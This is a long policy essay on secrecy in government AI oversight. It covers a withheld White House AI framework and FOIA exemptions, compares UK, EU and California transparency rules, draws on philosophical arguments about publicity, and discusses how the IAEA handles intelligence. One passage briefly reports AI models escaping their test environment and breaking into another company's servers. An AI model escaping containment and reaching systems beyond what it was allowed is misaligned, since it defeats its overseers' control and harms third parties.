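**Exemption 3** covers information that another law requires or allows agencies to withhold. ONCD relied on the same 2015 law that supports GOLD EAGLE. That law keeps what companies tell the government about cyber threats out of public releases. It could clearly protect a company's report of a software flaw, but how it applies to rules the government wrote is less clear, unless those rules repeat something a company shared.

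**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from someone else. ONCD claimed it for the messages about trusted partners because it had drawn the partner list from confidential customer lists. Competitors could use a list of a company's customers. But the messages probably also show whom the government approved for early access to powerful models, which a reader would need to know to detect favouritism. The government could perhaps publish its criteria, or the number of partners in each industry, without naming any customer.

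**Exemption 5** covers internal documents that an agency could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD invoked its protections for legal advice, discussions before a decision, and communications with the president. These protections fit the draft order well because it contains a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal powers. The draft is also the only record the government offered on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still has no document that explains that basis.

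Withholding the finished framework is harder to justify. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies may protect the discussions that lead to a policy but generally have to disclose the policy they adopt. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a separate request for the framework. "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records", he said in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

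The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents as well. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, which officials had distributed widely within the government. A framework that companies have read is probably even harder to describe as confidential advice to the president.

A judge could test these claims by reading the 60 pages in private. On 6 November Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no ruling on them in the documents it reviewed. Members of Congress have complained, including Representative Lori Trahan, who told the Daily Signal that the White House's decision to block the framework's release was "disappointing". Complaints don't oblige the White House to produce anything, but a congressional committee could issue a subpoena. Congress could also make the renewal of GOLD EAGLE's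 legal protection conditional on seeing the programme's terms.

### Is there anything to hide?

The government has said little publicly about its reasons beyond the legal grounds in the letter. The White House has argued that some parts of the evaluations must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. That is a good reason to withhold test questions and dangerous results. The order already allows this by classifying the tests, and Protect Democracy has not asked for them.

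A column in Semafor in August was more sympathetic to the White House than most commentary. The writer admitted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence. But he thought the government had very little to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is young and private companies know more about it than officials do. He saw the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. That knowledge could help it attack and defend computer networks, and it would want to keep such plans private anyway.

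He may well be right about the state of the science, but that is a weak reason to withhold the document. If the framework requires very little, publishing it would reveal very little to an attacker. It would also stop people from assuming a model is safe because the government has reviewed it. The argument about cyber operations is stronger, but it applies to what officials do with a model once they have access. They could keep that secret and still publish the conditions on which companies grant access.

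Critics worry most about favouritism. A company whose customers can use a model weeks before anyone else has an advantage over its rivals, and according to Protect Democracy two of the leading developers are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Because the criteria for choosing partners are secret, a company left out can't find out why, and nobody else can tell whether officials considered security or repaid a favour. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Neither document shows that officials have chosen a partner for an improper reason, but the critics object that outsiders couldn't detect it if they had.

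The other worry is that outsiders can't catch mistakes in the government's review. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the incident, and two outside research groups had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy points out that these researchers can't know whether the government's review checks for the same kind of failure, so if it doesn't, they can't tell officials what is missing.

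There are sensible reasons to keep some rules secret. A developer that knows the score at which a model becomes "covered" could train its model to stay just below it, and thieves could use a published list of trusted partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. Neither reason applies to the length of the review, the officials who make the decision or a company's right to object. The government has kept both the rules and the evaluations from the public, so outsiders "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the tests, as Aya Ibrahim put it in AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. Many people also object to secret rules on moral grounds, regardless of any practical harm.

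### What the British testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also keeps a lot secret, but it is more open than the American government has recently been. Since 2024 it has offered Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, as a free download, so outsiders can study how the tests work without seeing the most dangerous questions. It has also published its findings on Mythos and its report on the cyber test that went wrong.

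AISI doesn't publish everything. It sometimes withholds the names of the models it tested, and the public depends on it to decide which results are safe to release. But readers of its reports can at least see what sort of work it does and complain about what is missing.

AISI can only report on the models it gets to test, so the White House's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI also put later British publications at risk. There is no sign that this was the purpose, and AISI reportedly still got access to the latest models. But such requests from a government that publishes little could reduce what the public learns from a more open one.

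### Public rules and confidential reports in Europe and California

The European Union and California have put their main rules in published laws but keep much of the information they collect confidential. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission must publish a list of these models, whereas an American company may never announce that its model is "covered". Because the European threshold is public, anyone can point out that developers could try to stay below it and that computing power is a crude measure of danger.

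Most of what developers then tell the Commission's AI Office is confidential. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, the effectiveness of inspections and national security, among other things. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules reduce the damage from a leak, but deleting data could make it harder to check old decisions.

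Independent experts gave the Commission a voluntary code of practice in 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including the developer's risk assessment and precautions. The developer has to publish a summary only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore know a great deal about a model when the public has read only a short description of it, or nothing.

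California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new advanced model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments, including how far they involved outside evaluators. The developers do the testing, so the reliability of these reports depends on them, but the law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

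More sensitive information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report serious safety incidents to it, usually within 15 days, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public-records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without identifying the companies, so residents will probably not be able to tell which company was responsible for an incident.

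SB 53 also lets a developer remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

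## When can secrecy be justified to the people it is kept from?

California's rule on removed passages assumes that people can reasonably accept not knowing something if they know why it is withheld. Philosophers have debated that assumption since the eighteenth century, mostly in relation to parliaments and armies, but much of what they say also applies to an AI inspectorate.

### Kant's test

In an appendix to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if everyone would oppose a ruler's principle once he admitted it, this must be because it threatens them all with injustice.

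One of Kant's examples is a state that promises to help another but privately reserves the right to break its word if its own survival is at stake. Nobody would make an alliance with a state that announced this, so Kant concludes that the principle is wrong. A government that signed an agreement to limit AI training while secretly planning to break it once doing so looked profitable would fail the test in the same way.

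The test can show that a principle is unfair, but passing it doesn't prove that a principle is fair. As Kant noted, a state with overwhelming power has no need to hide its plans, so it could announce thoroughly unfair ones and still carry them out.

The test also seems to rule out some harmless secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes a police operation against the mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that doesn't make the operation unjust. The obvious answer is to test a more general principle, such as "the police may carry out raids without warning", which the police can announce without spoiling any raid. But Kant did not explain how general the principle should be. An official could make almost any secret pass the test by describing it as "withholding information that would do harm".

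The philosopher David Luban suggested a revision that the encyclopedia considers sound. If publishing a principle would defeat its purpose, that counts against it only when people would resist the principle at least partly for morally good reasons. Criminals who avoid a raid have no such reasons, but companies do when they protest that an inspectorate goes easy on its friends. This helps, but someone has to decide which objections are good, and an official who decides that in private will probably be lenient with himself.

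Kant's test doesn't prevent this, because it is hypothetical. He asked whether a principle could survive publicity before an ideal, rational audience, and an official can claim that it would without publishing anything. Luban thought the best way to get principles that could survive publicity was to make officials more likely to face it in practice.

### Bentham's rule and its exceptions

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted real publicity from the start, and made the case in "Of Publicity", a chapter of his *Essay on Political Tactics* (1791, in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*). He thought that nothing restrains powerful people, who face constant temptations, as reliably as knowing that the public is watching. Publicity also helps honest officials, because people tend to suspect whatever they can't see. Some of his contemporaries objected that the public was too ignorant to judge.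 Bentham answered that people would judge anyway, and would judge worse without the facts.

Jeremy Bentham thought an assembly should make its proceedings public except when publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people, or punish guilty people too severely. The exception for enemies covers most of the dangerous information in an inspectorate's files, and the one for innocent people could protect an employee who reports her own company. The exception for the guilty is easier to abuse. A developer could argue that news of a small fault, already repaired, would scare away its customers, and any developer with a fault could make the same argument.

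Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be the system of a regular government. He wrote this just after setting out exceptions, so he was objecting to routine secrecy, not to every secret. He also thought that those who want a secret should have to justify it. In a footnote to his plan for perpetual peace, part of *The Principles of International Law*, he asked them at least to describe a case in which openness would cause "a specific mischief". A general warning about national security would not meet that standard.

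Bentham was more willing to accept secrecy for people with little power. He supported secret ballots where open voting would expose voters to pressure from a private interest. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* discusses a residence he designed where unmarried pregnant women could live out of public view. An inspectorate could use the same reasoning more easily to protect its witnesses than to protect itself.

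### Thompson's dilemma

Bentham's exceptions leave a problem that the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). One can set out his argument in steps:

1. Some policies are legitimate only if citizens consent to them, or can at least hold officials to account for them.
2. Citizens can't do either without knowing what the policy is.
3. Some of these policies would fail if citizens knew about them, because other people would know too.

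Officials then have to choose between an effective policy without consent and an ineffective one with it. Thompson argues that both sides of the conflict can be democratic. For example, citizens may want the police to use unmarked cars, which wouldn't work if the police published the number plates.

One could reject the first step of Thompson's argument. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits the argument using the idea that political authority is *content-independent*, meaning that a legitimate government's decisions bind citizens because of who made them, whether or not citizens agree with them. Perhaps, then, citizens need to accept only the procedure for making decisions, not each decision. But they would still need some way to notice when officials exceed their authority, which is hard if they don't know what the officials have done.

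Governments more often reply that the secrecy is necessary. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026) objects that a government that sets aside the normal limits on its power in an emergency needs a further principle that permits this. Showing that a secret is useful does not supply that principle. Secrecy also keeps citizens from taking part in decisions about rules they must live under, even if officials choose well.

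Thompson considered compromises that keep the secret but recover some of the citizens' consent. Officials can disclose a policy after it has served its purpose, so that citizens can judge it afterwards. Or they can disclose the type of policy in advance and hide only the particular case, as the police do when they say they use unmarked cars.

He also insisted on second-order publicity, which would require officials to justify the secrecy in a process that is not itself secret. Telling citizens that inspectors may arrive unannounced discloses a type of policy. Second-order publicity would also require an open argument about why the inspection dates must be secret, who chooses them and when the secrecy ends.

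### Three hard cases

The compromises work well when an AI inspectorate visits a data centre without warning. Legislators can provide for such visits in law in advance and debate the reasons in public, and the inspectorate can publish the date of each visit afterwards. Without a list of past visits, outsiders who knew only the general rule could not tell whether the inspectorate kept returning to one company, perhaps because that company had annoyed a minister.

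Suppose that testers discover a flaw in software that hospitals use. If they publish it at once, attackers can exploit it before the hospitals have a fix. The testers could instead tell the maker and publish the details after a fixed period, as security researchers often do. This works if the maker can fix the flaw in that time. But a flaw in the design of a chip often can't be fixed in chips already in use, so the testers can only guess when it will be safe to publish.

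Citizens' consent to a type of policy can also fail to justify a particular secret. They might agree to a rule that the inspectorate may withhold a flaw "while disclosure would endanger security". Officials could then report a flaw to an intelligence service, which might ask them not to tell the maker so that the service can use the flaw to spy on foreign users. The wording arguably covers this, but citizens who expected the secrecy to protect hospitals would be surprised that it kept them exposed. If criminals found the same flaw and stole patients' records, disclosing it later would not get the records back. A rule that allowed secrecy only while someone was working on a repair would prevent this use, but legislators can rule out only the uses they have thought of.

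**A finding that would end an agreement.** In the last and hardest case, two rival states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and inspectors find signs that one of them is doing so. The inspectors might be wrong. If they publish, the other state may start its own training at once, and getting either state to stop again could be very difficult. If they wait, the citizens of the state that kept its word will go on accepting a limit that the other side may be ignoring.

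Disclosure after the event does little for those citizens. By the time they read about the finding, the cheating state may have finished its model, and their own government will have lost months in which it could have reacted. They can punish the officials who kept quiet, which may make the next officials more careful, but they can no longer influence the decision.

A published rule could let inspectors keep a suspected violation secret for 30 days while they check it, provided they tell both governments. That is much better than leaving the decision to the head of the inspectorate. But the rule would not cover officials who had confirmed the violation and stayed silent to save the agreement, and citizens would be unlikely to find out unless someone leaked it. The inspectorate also couldn't announce that it was using the rule, because that would reveal that it had found something.

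American agencies deal with a similar problem by refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a *Glomar response*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the legitimate grounds for such a response and someone checks how officials use it. It would work for an inspectorate only if inspectors routinely refused to comment on possible violations, even when they had none to report. Otherwise, a refusal would reveal that they had found one.

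If people know that inspectors may withhold bad news for 30 days, they will be less reassured by a month without any. It still seems better to publish the rule and accept some loss of confidence. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right, and that people who believed this should keep the belief itself fairly secret. An inspectorate that followed him would hide the 30-day rule to preserve public confidence. But people would then be relying on an assurance that the inspectors knew to be weaker than it looked, and states might plan their defence around it.

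### Secret facts and secret rules

In the first two cases the secret is mainly a fact, such as a date or the location of a flaw. A secret rule is harder to defend. A rule determines what officials may do and what other people must do, and people can't obey, challenge or vote to change a rule they have never seen. A rule also applies to many cases, often for years, whereas a date stops being sensitive once it has passed.

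Even under Thompson's compromises, citizens can accept a secret fact only if they know the rule that allows it, because otherwise they have nothing to consent to. Kant's test leads to a similar result, since it applies to the principle behind an action and can allow the action itself to stay secret.

Officials can also create a secret rule by interpreting a public one. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress allowed the FBI to demand business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a court that met in secret accepted that "relevant" could cover records of millions of Americans' phone calls, nearly all of which had no connection to terrorism. Hardly anyone knew of this interpretation until 2013, although the law itself was public. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised this mass collection of phone records. An AI inspectorate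 with published rules would therefore also have to publish how it interprets them, at least when an interpretation gives it more power than a reader would expect.

Some rules have to stay partly secret. An inspectorate may hide the score at which a model becomes "covered", much as a tax office may hide the figures that trigger an audit. But the inspectorate can announce that a secret threshold exists and let a company that has crossed it appeal.

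### Can openness make decisions worse?

The arguments so far are for keeping information from enemies or cheats. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Prat (2005) gives a different reason for secrecy. He shows that an expert may make worse decisions because the people he works for can watch him.

In Prat's model, an expert gets private evidence and makes a decision. He wants to look competent because his career depends on it. His employer may see only whether the decision was right, or may also see the decision itself. Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it can describe someone who tests AI models. Half of the AI models are dangerous, and half of the testers are good. A good tester always recognises a dangerous model, but on a harmless one his evidence is no better than a coin toss. A bad tester's evidence is never better than a coin toss. The testers don't know which kind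 they are.

Suppose the public learns only whether each tester was right. If testers report honestly, the public will think a tester has a 60 per cent chance of being good after a correct report and a 40 per cent chance after a mistake. A tester who wants to look good should therefore follow his evidence, because that gives him his best chance of being right, which is five in eight.

Now suppose that the public also sees what he reported. If it expects honest reports, it will estimate the chance that he is good like this:

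| Report | The model proves dangerous | The model proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Harmless" | 0 | 1/2 |

A tester who reports danger never looks worse than one who reports that the model is harmless, and may look much better. So even a tester whose evidence suggests the model is harmless will call it dangerous. Every tester has this incentive, so the public can't keep expecting honest reports. Watching more closely therefore leaves the public knowing less, because the reports stop depending on the evidence. They are right only half the time, and the public can no longer tell good testers from bad ones.

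This argument for secrecy depends on one report being much better evidence of skill than the other. If good testers also recognised at least three out of four harmless models, they could report honestly in public, and the public would learn more about them than it would from results alone. The argument therefore applies only where officials can look skilled by giving the expected answer. That could easily happen in AI testing, because people remember the tester who missed a dangerous model, but hardly anyone notices a false alarm if the model never goes on sale.

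There is little evidence that real officials behave this way. Prat mentions a study of American investment funds in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals watched the pension managers more closely and asked them to explain their strategies. That result is consistent with his theory, but he presents the theory as only one possible explanation.

Prat's argument also doesn't justify hiding everything. In his model, keeping decisions secret improves them because the expert still has to worry about results. If the public sees neither the decisions nor the results, a tester has no reputation to gain by being right. Prat infers that officials should not reveal a decision before people can see its consequences, and notes that Sweden, with its long tradition of open government, keeps documents closed until officials have carried out the decision. Yet a delay will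 not always be enough. In the example above, the public eventually sees both the report and the result, and testers who expect this still conform.

### Private discussion and public reasons

Governments have long made a less formal version of Prat's argument. In 1974 the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect their remarks to become public may choose their words to protect themselves rather than to help reach a good decision. Leiden University's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) describes how the British government refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, arguing that ministers needed confidentiality to govern effectively. The worry is reasonable, because a junior inspector who doubts her team's conclusion may say so in a closed meeting but stay silent if she expects to read her words in a newspaper.

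Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* discusses a more far-reaching proposal by the philosopher Brian Kogelmann that legislators should vote by secret ballot and hold much of their debate behind closed doors. His argument rests on political equality. Voters can use a published voting record to hold a legislator to account, but a lobbyist can also use it to check whether a legislator he paid voted the way he wanted. On an inspectorate's board, a powerful state could use the record to punish members that voted against it. The obvious drawback of a secret ballot is that citizens could not tell how their own representative had voted either.

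Kogelmann would still let citizens know which bills had passed and by how many votes. A reason to hold a discussion in private does not automatically justify hiding its outcome or the grounds for it. Judges discuss cases in private and then publish a judgment that explains the result. An inspectorate could do much the same, publishing the rule it applied, the kind of evidence it had, how sure it was and the main objection it rejected, without revealing which inspector said what. Outsiders could then check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, and whether the inspectorate treated a similar case differently last year.

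Officials may publish respectable reasons that were not their real ones. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that even this hypocrisy has a "civilizing force", because people who speak in public have to appeal to something better than their own interest. An inspectorate can't write that it cleared a model because the developer is a friend of the president, so it has to find another reason, and sometimes there won't be a plausible one.

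Publishing reasons doesn't entirely solve Prat's problem, because an inspectorate also has a reputation to protect and may prefer to call every doubtful model dangerous. It can't avoid this by hiding its conclusions, because companies and citizens have to act on them. In Prat's model, though, fear of failure keeps experts honest, and the easier it is to see results, the more open decisions can safely be. So the inspectorate should also report, a year or two later, which of its warnings and assurances turned out to be wrong.

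## Does a promise of confidentiality make states and firms reveal more?

A more practical argument for secrecy is that people tell an organisation more if they trust it to keep quiet. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) makes this argument about international organisations, which often depend on evidence that only a government or a company has. If this is right, states and firms would soon give less information to an AI inspectorate that published everything it received.

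### The disclosure dilemma

During the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, satellite photographs and intercepted messages could sometimes show where mass graves were and who had ordered the killings. But when Germany released drone photographs, it alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the graves and scatter the evidence. The United States helped set up and fund a war crimes tribunal but at first refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to the atrocities. The lead prosecutor soon complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments.

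Carnegie and Carson call this a *disclosure dilemma*. A government can benefit from revealing what it knows, for instance by getting a rival punished for a violation or clearing its own name. But other people may then act in ways that hurt it. They stop using a phone once they know it is tapped, and an informant may go to prison or die. The dilemma exists only if both the benefit and the harm are real. A government that doesn't mind the violation has no reason to reveal it, and one whose sources are already public loses little by speaking.

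Publishing intelligence can do serious harm even when it achieves its purpose. In 1962 President Kennedy's government published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won him support at home and damaged the Soviet Union's credibility. The next year the director of the CIA circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

Carnegie and Carson reject two simpler solutions. The first is for a government to publish its conclusion without the details. A court can't convict anyone on a summary, and other countries will suspect manipulation because the government usually has a stake in the result. The second is to show the details only to close allies. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear programme, but it may also need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia to get the IAEA's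 Board to act.

An international organisation can help if governments believe that it is impartial and can keep a secret. It limits who may see the evidence, has its own experts check it against other sources, and then tells all its members its conclusions. The Yugoslav tribunal adopted such protections, including holding more hearings behind closed doors and letting prosecutors use intelligence as a lead to other evidence. The United States then shared more intelligence, and in 1999 the prosecutors indicted Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. But NATO was bombing his country at the time, so Washington also had a stronger reason to incriminate him than a few years earlier.

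Almost half of international organisations have some process for protecting sensitive information, by Carnegie and Carson's count. The protection doesn't have to be perfect. An official at one organisation told them that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but still found the systems useful because most other governments could not get in. Carnegie and Carson conclude that leaks from the organisations they studied are rare, but they rely partly on interviews with people who work there, who have a reason to say that leaks are rare.

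### Intelligence for nuclear inspectors

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors did little more than account for nuclear material at sites that governments had declared (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Information from other governments then helped them find a secret weapons programme in Iraq. That December, the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, told its Board that the agency would have become a "paper tiger" if inspectors had relied on officials in Baghdad. He proposed that two specialists, reporting directly to him, should receive and assess intelligence from member states.

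Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, describe how this proposal split the Board. Western governments supported Blix, while developing countries objected that the agency would be working from the files of national intelligence services. The Board reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information but did not adopt Blix's call for all members to report what they knew about violations elsewhere. Even so, by May 1993 his staff were collecting and analysing what members sent them.

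Carnegie and Carson test their theory in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of their book, using the IAEA's growing ability to protect intelligence. They collected new data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency and examined all the cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The chapter's summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is little help in estimating how much more a new inspectorate would learn by spending more on security.

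A before-and-after comparison also cannot easily separate the effect of the agency's new protections from the effects of other changes in those years. The Cold War ended, which Carnegie and Carson think made the reforms possible. The discovery in Iraq gave governments a new reason to look for hidden programmes. In 1995 the Board approved the use of satellite images and environmental samples, and the additional protocol followed in 1997. Any of these could have led governments to share more, or discouraged states from building secret facilities. Carnegie and Carson control for many other explanations, but statistical controls help less when so much changes at once.

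The outcomes are hard to measure, too. Nobody can count the intelligence that governments keep to themselves, so the data can show that they shared more, but not that they shared a larger part of what they knew. Researchers can count only the disclosures that left a trace, and an agency that guards its secrets better should leave fewer traces, so the data would tend to understate any increase in sharing. The fall in suspected facilities is more ambiguous, because it could mean that states gave up their programmes or that they hid them better. The evidence that governments shared more is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing stopped anyone from building a secret facility.

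### Companies' secrets

Governments face the same dilemma when the evidence belongs to their companies. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it, which made it look more guilty. In a later dispute, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipbuilders' costs because competitors could have used them. The EU couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a violation.

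The World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears such disputes, later strengthened its protection for business information. According to Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, governments then supplied more of this information, and trade cooperation increased in the industries where it matters. One of their measures, how much the parties redacted from their submissions, is fairly direct evidence of openness between the parties. The finding on trade cooperation needs more caution because trade depends on so many other things.

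Trade law has detailed rules for using evidence without publishing it. An annex to a trade agreement published by India's Department of Commerce (2025) lets a panel state conclusions drawn from confidential information, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. After the case, each government has to destroy the other's documents, return them or keep them confidential. In some American trade cases, lawyers who sign a protective order may read the other side's confidential documents but may not show them to their clients. The accused company can therefore contest the evidence without learning a competitor's secrets.

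An AI inspectorate could copy most of these rules. A developer might explain how it trains its models if it were sure that its competitors would never find out. But under Carnegie and Carson's theory, a company has a reason to share evidence only if the evidence clears it or incriminates someone else. A developer whose own tests show that its model is dangerous has no such reason, so the inspectorate might need a legal power to demand the results. Some developers voluntarily let government testers examine their models, perhaps because they want help fixing problems or good relations with officials, but evidence from trade disputes is of little use in judging those motives.

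Confidentiality can also hurt third parties. The WTO encourages governments to settle disputes in private talks, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (Kucik and Pelc, 2015) argues that this lets them strike deals that disadvantage other countries. The study examined trade in the products involved in every dispute between 1995 and 2011. Confidentiality protections can also become politically hard to keep. Carnegie and Carson say that a body that arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and governments weakened its confidentiality system after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy.

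### Who supplies the intelligence

Even a government that trusts an organisation completely will not tell it everything. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to inform on their rivals and protect their friends. If France gave a tribunal intelligence about one Serbian leader, outsiders would not know whether France had withheld intelligence about another. Only a few states have large intelligence services, so those states can influence whom an agency investigates without giving it orders.

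Carnegie and Carson think that an agency's reputation can survive this, partly because outsiders can't see who supplied which information or what the suppliers held back. They may be right, but if an agency looks impartial only because nobody can check, its reputation is poor evidence that it is impartial.

Governments may also stay silent for reasons other than protecting their sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicising violations can weaken a rule, because people learn how often others break it and feel more threatened. A government that wants to protect the rule will therefore publicise violations selectively. Better security at the inspectorate would not persuade such a government to share its evidence if it expected the inspectorate to announce the violation.

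The best-known dispute over the use of intelligence concerns documents from Iran's nuclear archive. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents cut open safes in a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from the archive, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Israel shared documents from the archive with the IAEA. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, complained at the United Nations that the agency had not asked Iran a single question about them.

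In 2020 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and requested access to two sites, but its reports did not mention the archive. Iran answered that papers containing "fabricated information" from intelligence services did not entitle the agency to make such requests. In June the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to allow access. Russia and China voted against it, and it was the first safeguards resolution in almost ten years that the Board had not adopted by consensus.

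Every party to this dispute had its own interests. Iran wanted to avoid the inspections. Israel opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and Netanyahu announced the discovery a few days before the United States withdrew from it. Russia supplies Iran with nuclear technology. Maslov and Ustinov, Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, worry that someone might use the agency against "inconvenient" countries. They report that Russia wants the agency to use intelligence from other states in its planning and conclusions only if agency staff are ready to defend that intelligence in an open discussion with member states.

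That rule would remove most of the protection that persuades governments to share intelligence. An agency could hardly promise to hide who supplied an intercepted call if it might have to defend the intercept to the government that made the call. The two diplomats also, more modestly, ask the agency to describe in detail how it filters and checks intelligence. It could do that without exposing anyone, and in 2014 it published a first description of its procedures. The diplomats acknowledge that intelligence from other states lay behind almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, which suggests that the agency would miss a lot without it.

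Critics outside Russia and Iran have made the same request. Hibbs wrote in *Intel Inside* (2012) that specialists had been quietly changing the safeguards system without explaining this to member states. Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes an assessment by Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA verification policy coordinator, and Robert Kelley, a former American nuclear weapons scientist. They called the agency's lack of a "transparent process" a structural weakness.

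Rauf went further in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, saying that inspections became more political as the agency came to rely on intelligence from certain states. These states often insist that the agency conceal their identity and keep the information from the accused state. This is an example of the *third-party rule*, under which whoever receives secret information may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. The accused state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence, so it can't point out a forgery or offer an innocent explanation. Rauf also noted that the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. He sits on the advisory board of the PIR Center, the Russian think tank that published the interview, but he did not simply repeat the Russian position. He thought the agency had regained its reputation for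 technical independence under its current Director General, Rafael Grossi.

### Checking what governments hand over

In its defence, the agency says it treats intelligence as a reason to ask questions, not as proof. Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, replied to Netanyahu in 2018 that the agency took no information at face value and compared everything with its other evidence. Rauf accepts that intelligence can justify a question, provided that inspectors find further evidence before they do more. In Syria, other governments told the agency about a suspected secret reactor, but inspectors also found signs of undeclared nuclear material at two sites and could then demand an explanation based on their own findings.

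The Board may still condemn a country for refusing to answer a question, as it did with Iran, even though the intelligence that prompted the question remains unproven. But if the agency ignored all intelligence, it would depend on what governments chose to declare, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to effective verification.

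The IAEA has at least once shown that intelligence was false, so Rauf's claim that it also cannot independently verify intelligence "by definition" is too strong. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush repeated a British claim that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium in Africa. The next month the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to record a deal between Iraq and Niger. Inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations about these transactions were unfounded.

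The agency could do this because it had the documents. If Washington had sent only a summary, inspectors would have had no signatures to compare, which supports Carnegie and Carson's objection to removing the details. Papers from a foreign ministry are also unusually easy to check, and an anonymous informant's claims would be much harder to test.

The State Department's intelligence bureau had already called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" in 2002, according to the Carnegie Endowment's comparison of pre-war claims about Iraq. But the bureau wrote this in a classified report, and the public did not see it until July 2003. ElBaradei announced his conclusion publicly, so governments and citizens could use it in the debate over the war. The invasion still began thirteen days later, but in July the White House admitted that the claim should not have been in the president's speech.

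## What may the public see of the IAEA's nuclear inspections?

ElBaradei's announcement about the Niger documents was unusually frank. Normally the IAEA may not publish what its inspectors learn inside a country, and even the governments on its Board see only part of it.

### Who may know what

The IAEA's oldest confidentiality rule is Article VII.F of its Statute, the treaty that set up the agency. It forbids the Director General and staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. This duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so inspectors can report their findings to their superiors, who can report them to the Board.

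Agreements with individual states go into more detail, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the standard texts. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and their agreements follow a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 of the model forbids the agency to give information it obtains through safeguards to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information about a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as its work requires. The Board may also publish summarised information about nuclear material if the states concerned agree.

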